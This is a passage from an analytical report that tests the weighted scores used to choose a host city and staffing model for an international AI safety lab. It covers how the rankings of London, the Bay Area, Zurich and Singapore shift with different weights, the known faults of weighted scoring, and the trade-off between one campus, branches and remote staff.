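When one weight rises in these tests, the other four shrink in proportion.

The Bay Area overtakes London if the weight on talent rises from 40 to about 53 percent, and Montreal does if the weight on cost rises from 10 to about 33 percent. London ranks first within those limits, so members don't have to settle disagreements about weights that fall inside them.

London's lead depends more on how many local people would switch. If that share falls from 20 percent to just under 10 percent in London alone, the Bay Area comes first. London's share could fall because about 50 of its 120 specialists work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and Britain might not want the lab to recruit them. London still leads by 66 to 64 without them, and by 64 to 61 if only 1.2 percent of specialists elsewhere would move. If both are true, the Bay Area leads by 61 to 58.

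The Bay Area's figure is at least as doubtful, because AI companies there pay far more than the lab would. If only 10 percent of its specialists would move to the lab, its total drops to 47, which puts it last.

Paris gains most if the allied lab is willing to train people. *Global Tech Talent Guidebook 2025* (2025), by the property company CBRE, counts people who list AI skills on LinkedIn: 71,000 in the Bay Area, 33,000 in London and 26,000 in Paris. The ratio between the Bay Area and London is almost the same as for safety specialists, so that comparison would not change. But if specialists were distributed in the same way, Paris would have 95 instead of none, and its total would rise to 66, putting it in second place.

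That may overstate Paris's position. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that France lost 45 percent of its AI researchers and engineers in a year in Interface's data, although changes in method may explain part of the fall. If the 95 also fell by 45 percent, Paris would have 61 points and come third.

For the lab with China, Singapore overtakes Zurich if the weight on cost rises from 10 to just under 15 percent, or if Singapore's political score rises from 60 to 72. Founders could reasonably make either change. However, Zurich's cost score is probably too low, because it ignores the tax exemption that the lab's foreign staff might get.

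The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, advises scoring options without cost and then comparing each option's total score with its cost. Without cost, Zurich leads Singapore by 79 to 64. The founders would have to decide whether those 15 points are worth employing fewer than half as many researchers on the same budget. The guide adds that British policy allows this kind of scoring only for narrowing down a long list of spending options. The founders could likewise use the scores to pick two cities and then cost both in detail.

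### Known faults of weighted scores

The most common fault is double counting. Visas affect how many people a lab can hire, so a separate score for easy visas would count the same advantage again. Dodgson and colleagues suggest testing for this by imagining two options that are equal in every other respect. If a lab could hire the same people in either of two cities, few founders would care which city processed visas faster. They would still care whether employees' partners could work, since that helps people stay, so the entry score covers partners' right to work but not visa processing times. Some overlap remains, because that right also affects who moves.

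Another fault is choosing weights without looking at the range of scores. Suppose 100 points for talent required 600 reachable staff instead of 60. The Bay Area would then score about 10 and London about 7. Talent would still have a weight of 40 percent, but the Bay Area's lead from talent would shrink from 11.6 points in the total score to 1.2. Founders therefore can't set a weight just by agreeing that "talent matters most." The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which they compare how much it matters to go from 0 to 100 on each scale.

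Removing one city from the comparison can change the order of the others, a fault called rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear's work on the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular scoring method. Rank reversal can also happen when the best option on each criterion gets 100 and the worst gets 0, a scale recommended by the British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*.

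Rescaling the allied lab's scores in this way gives the Bay Area 40.0 points and Montreal 39.4. Removing Zurich, which is last, puts Montreal ahead by 48 to 40, though nothing about Montreal or the Bay Area has changed. Zurich had the best score for legal status, so without it Montreal's middling 60 becomes the highest in that category.

A government could exploit this by entering a city that has no chance of winning. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves that fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this kind of reversal, so the scales here don't depend on which cities are compared.

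A weighted sum also assumes that founders can judge each criterion without knowing the scores on the others. They can't judge political acceptability this way if membership is undecided, because London is attractive to allies and unattractive to China. Scoring an allies-only lab separately from one that includes China avoids the problem, whereas averaging their scores would select a city that suits neither.

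### One campus, branches or remote staff

The same formula can compare staffing models. People who live near a branch switch at the local rate. With remote staffing, everyone is assumed to switch at that rate because nobody has to move. This assumption favors remote staffing, since some people want an office. The allied lab has its hub in London and branches in San Francisco and Montreal. The lab with China has its hub in Zurich and branches in Singapore and London.

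| Staffing model | Allied lab: reachable staff | Allied lab: staff who can study secret weights | Lab with China: reachable staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single campus | 41 | 41 | 30 |
| Hub with two branches | 86 | 32 | 41 |
| Remote | 120 | 0 | 150 |

Branches would double the allied lab's staff but reduce the number who can study secret weights, because about ten people who would have moved to London would stay where they are. The branches are still worth opening if each person there contributes more than about a fifth as much as a colleague in London. That seems likely, since they could work on open models and query the secret ones remotely. The lab could also afford San Francisco salaries. The 41 researchers in London would cost only about £5.6 million a year, so a shortage of candidates would limit a lab with £66 million long before its budget did.

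Nearly all of the gain comes from San Francisco, which would have 52 people. Montreal would have two, far fewer than the 15 a branch needs to be stable, so the allied lab should open only the San Francisco branch. The guarded building rules out fully remote staffing.

For the lab with China, the branches would have about eight people in Singapore and six in London. Both are too small, and together they would add only 11 people to the total. Remote staffing would bring in five times as many people as a Zurich campus. It would remain ahead unless working apart cut each person's output by 80 percent, which is far more than any of the research on distance suggests, or only 1 percent of researchers would accept a remote job instead of the assumed 5 percent.

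But these recruits would be new to safety research, so a sensible compromise would be to train them in Zurich for a few months and then let them return home if they wished. The short stay might also attract people who would never move permanently, though the lab would have to arrange for every recruit to enter Switzerland.
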